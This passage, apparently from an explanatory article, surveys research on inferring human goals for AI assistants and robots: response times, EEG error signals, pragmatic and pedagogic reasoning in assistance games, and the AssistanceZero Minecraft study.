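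Response times can also help when many anonymous people answer one question each. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A with a gap of 2, and 30 percent prefer B with a gap of 6. The average preference favors B, but 62 percent of the choices go to A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that times and choices together are enough to recover the average preference, even if the system has to estimate the threshold from the same data. In tests on synthetic data and on real choices between rewards at different times, their method matched one that was given the threshold, whereas estimates from choices alone leveled off at a biased value.

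The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If the people who prefer B are also more cautious, their slower answers will make their preference look weaker than it is. Echenique and colleagues also note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that a model cannot always adapt to new people from examples of their choices alone, but can when response times are added.

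### Signals from the brain

When people notice an error, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way that scalp electrodes can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that the person had seen an error, and the robot earned more reward when that probability was low.

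This feedback contains no movement errors, but the decoder was right only 70 to 90 percent of the time for most of the 12 people whose recordings were used. At 80 percent accuracy, a signal about a close decision carries only 36 percent as much information as a perfectly decoded one, so the system needs nearly three times as many signals.

In the last third of training, the robot succeeded in 39 percent of attempts when it learned from the brain signals, 54 percent when it learned from a detailed reward designed by hand, and none when its only feedback was a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. The brain signals were recorded in an earlier experiment, so nobody was watching this robot as it learned. Kim and colleagues therefore show that a robot can learn from signals this noisy, but not that a person would produce useful signals when a robot merely passes closer to an obstacle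 than they would like.

### People who act in order to be understood

In an *assistance game*, another name for the cooperative game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person benefits if the machine infers the goal correctly. They may therefore choose an action partly to show the machine what the goal is, which is called *pedagogic* behavior. A *pragmatic* machine accounts for this and for what the person could have done instead, while a *literal* one interprets each action as if the person were working alone.

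*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants soup while their kitchen robot believes they want salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot fails to infer their goal, but a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the person must want soup.

They then calculated how often each of two teams would cook the right one of four meals. The first team had a literal robot and a person who ignored what the robot might learn, and the second had a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person.

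| Reliability of the person's choices | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

When its partner's choices are very noisy, the pragmatic robot does hardly better than the literal one and not much better than guessing. When the choices are moderately noisy, it does about as well as a literal robot whose partner never errs. The calculation involved no real people, so it doesn't show whether people would behave pedagogically in a kitchen.

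### The ceiling for a passive observer

Lazarski proved that even perfectly rational behavior can leave a literal robot with the wrong belief. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) illustrate this with a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

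Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If the robot's belief in the wide shape was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

2b / (1 + b).

If the robot starts with a 20 percent belief that the person wants the wide shape, that belief rises only to 33 percent, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Whenever the belief starts below one in three, the person can do nothing to get the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes they are.

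This is a limit on what one action can reveal. If the same person repeated the task with the same goal, each further block placed at the side would double the odds in favor of the wide shape, and after three tasks the robot would believe that shape was the goal. But if the same actions are best for both goals, the robot will not learn which goal the person has, however often it watches.

A pedagogic person, who acts to teach the robot their goal, can get past the limit with one action. Someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to place the first block on top, because this rules out the wide shape and shows the robot to put its own block at the side. A pragmatic robot, which takes this reasoning into account, can therefore conclude that a person who places the first block at the side wants the wide shape.

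A robot can learn a person's goal from one action if two conditions hold. Each goal must have its own best actions, once the person takes the robot's likely response into account. Signaling the goal this way must also leave the two able to do as well as if the robot had known it from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac provide an algorithm that checks these conditions and finds the right response for the robot.

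The second condition often fails on the slider. Suppose someone with a theta of 60 can't set the lamp's warmth but agrees with the system to signal "warmer" by moving the brightness to 100 and "cooler" by moving it to 0. With a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would obscure the message less than once in three million attempts. But they would lose about 16 units while signaling "warmer" or 36 while signaling "cooler", so the method would be practical only if they could move the slider back at once.

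### When the signal is noisy

The proof that one action is enough assumes a perfectly rational person. If the person's β is 1, the same equations give a pragmatic robot a 31 percent belief in the wide shape, which is no better than the literal robot's ceiling. The belief rises to 71 percent if the person's β is 5 and to 95 percent if it is 10. These figures assume a starting belief of 20 percent and a β of 1 for the robot that the person imagines they are working with.

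The signal is fragile. Someone who wants the tall shape has little reason to avoid placing the first block at the side, because the literal robot they imagine would probably complete the tall shape anyway. A little noise in their choice is therefore enough to make the two goals hard to tell apart.

Slips of the hand similarly remove the certainty, but a pragmatic robot still learns much more from each action than a literal one does. Suppose people always choose the right signal but put the block in the wrong place 10 percent of the time. One block at the side then raises the pragmatic robot's belief from 20 to 69 percent, and a second in a new task with the same goal raises it to 95 percent. A literal robot would need eight such blocks to become equally confident.

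A robot that wrongly assumes people are signaling can do worse than one that takes their actions literally. Suppose 80 percent of people want the tall shape and place their first block without thinking about the robot. Half of them place it at the side, and the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape for them, so it fails 40 percent of the time. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and fails only the 20 percent who want the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots are sensitive to such assumptions, but argue that the pragmatic robot is still preferable because it responds more to what people do, so anyone who knows how to ask for a shape can get it.

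### Learning to work together

People and machines may have to learn each other's signals through practice. The algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let a human and an assistant do this over many rounds. The benchmark is at least 63 percent of the best possible reward. The average shortfall from it shrinks roughly inversely with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. Halving it takes only four times as many if the two agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of human actions into strategies for the assistant.

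The human's algorithm rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt after each change. The human's preferences can differ in every round, provided the changes don't depend on what happened earlier. But the guarantee covers only a human who carries out the prescribed algorithm, not someone who learns in their own way or often makes mistakes.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game with real people in Minecraft. The person saw a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant had to infer this goal from what the person built, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant used a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then planned its own actions from those predictions.

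Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, once alone and once with each of three assistants. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than when they worked alone. The assistant also learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

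The choice of noise model made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight models of human behavior and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with models of rational or approximately Boltzmann-rational people did worst. The assistants that did best were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real people, based on only 18 recorded building sessions with five players.
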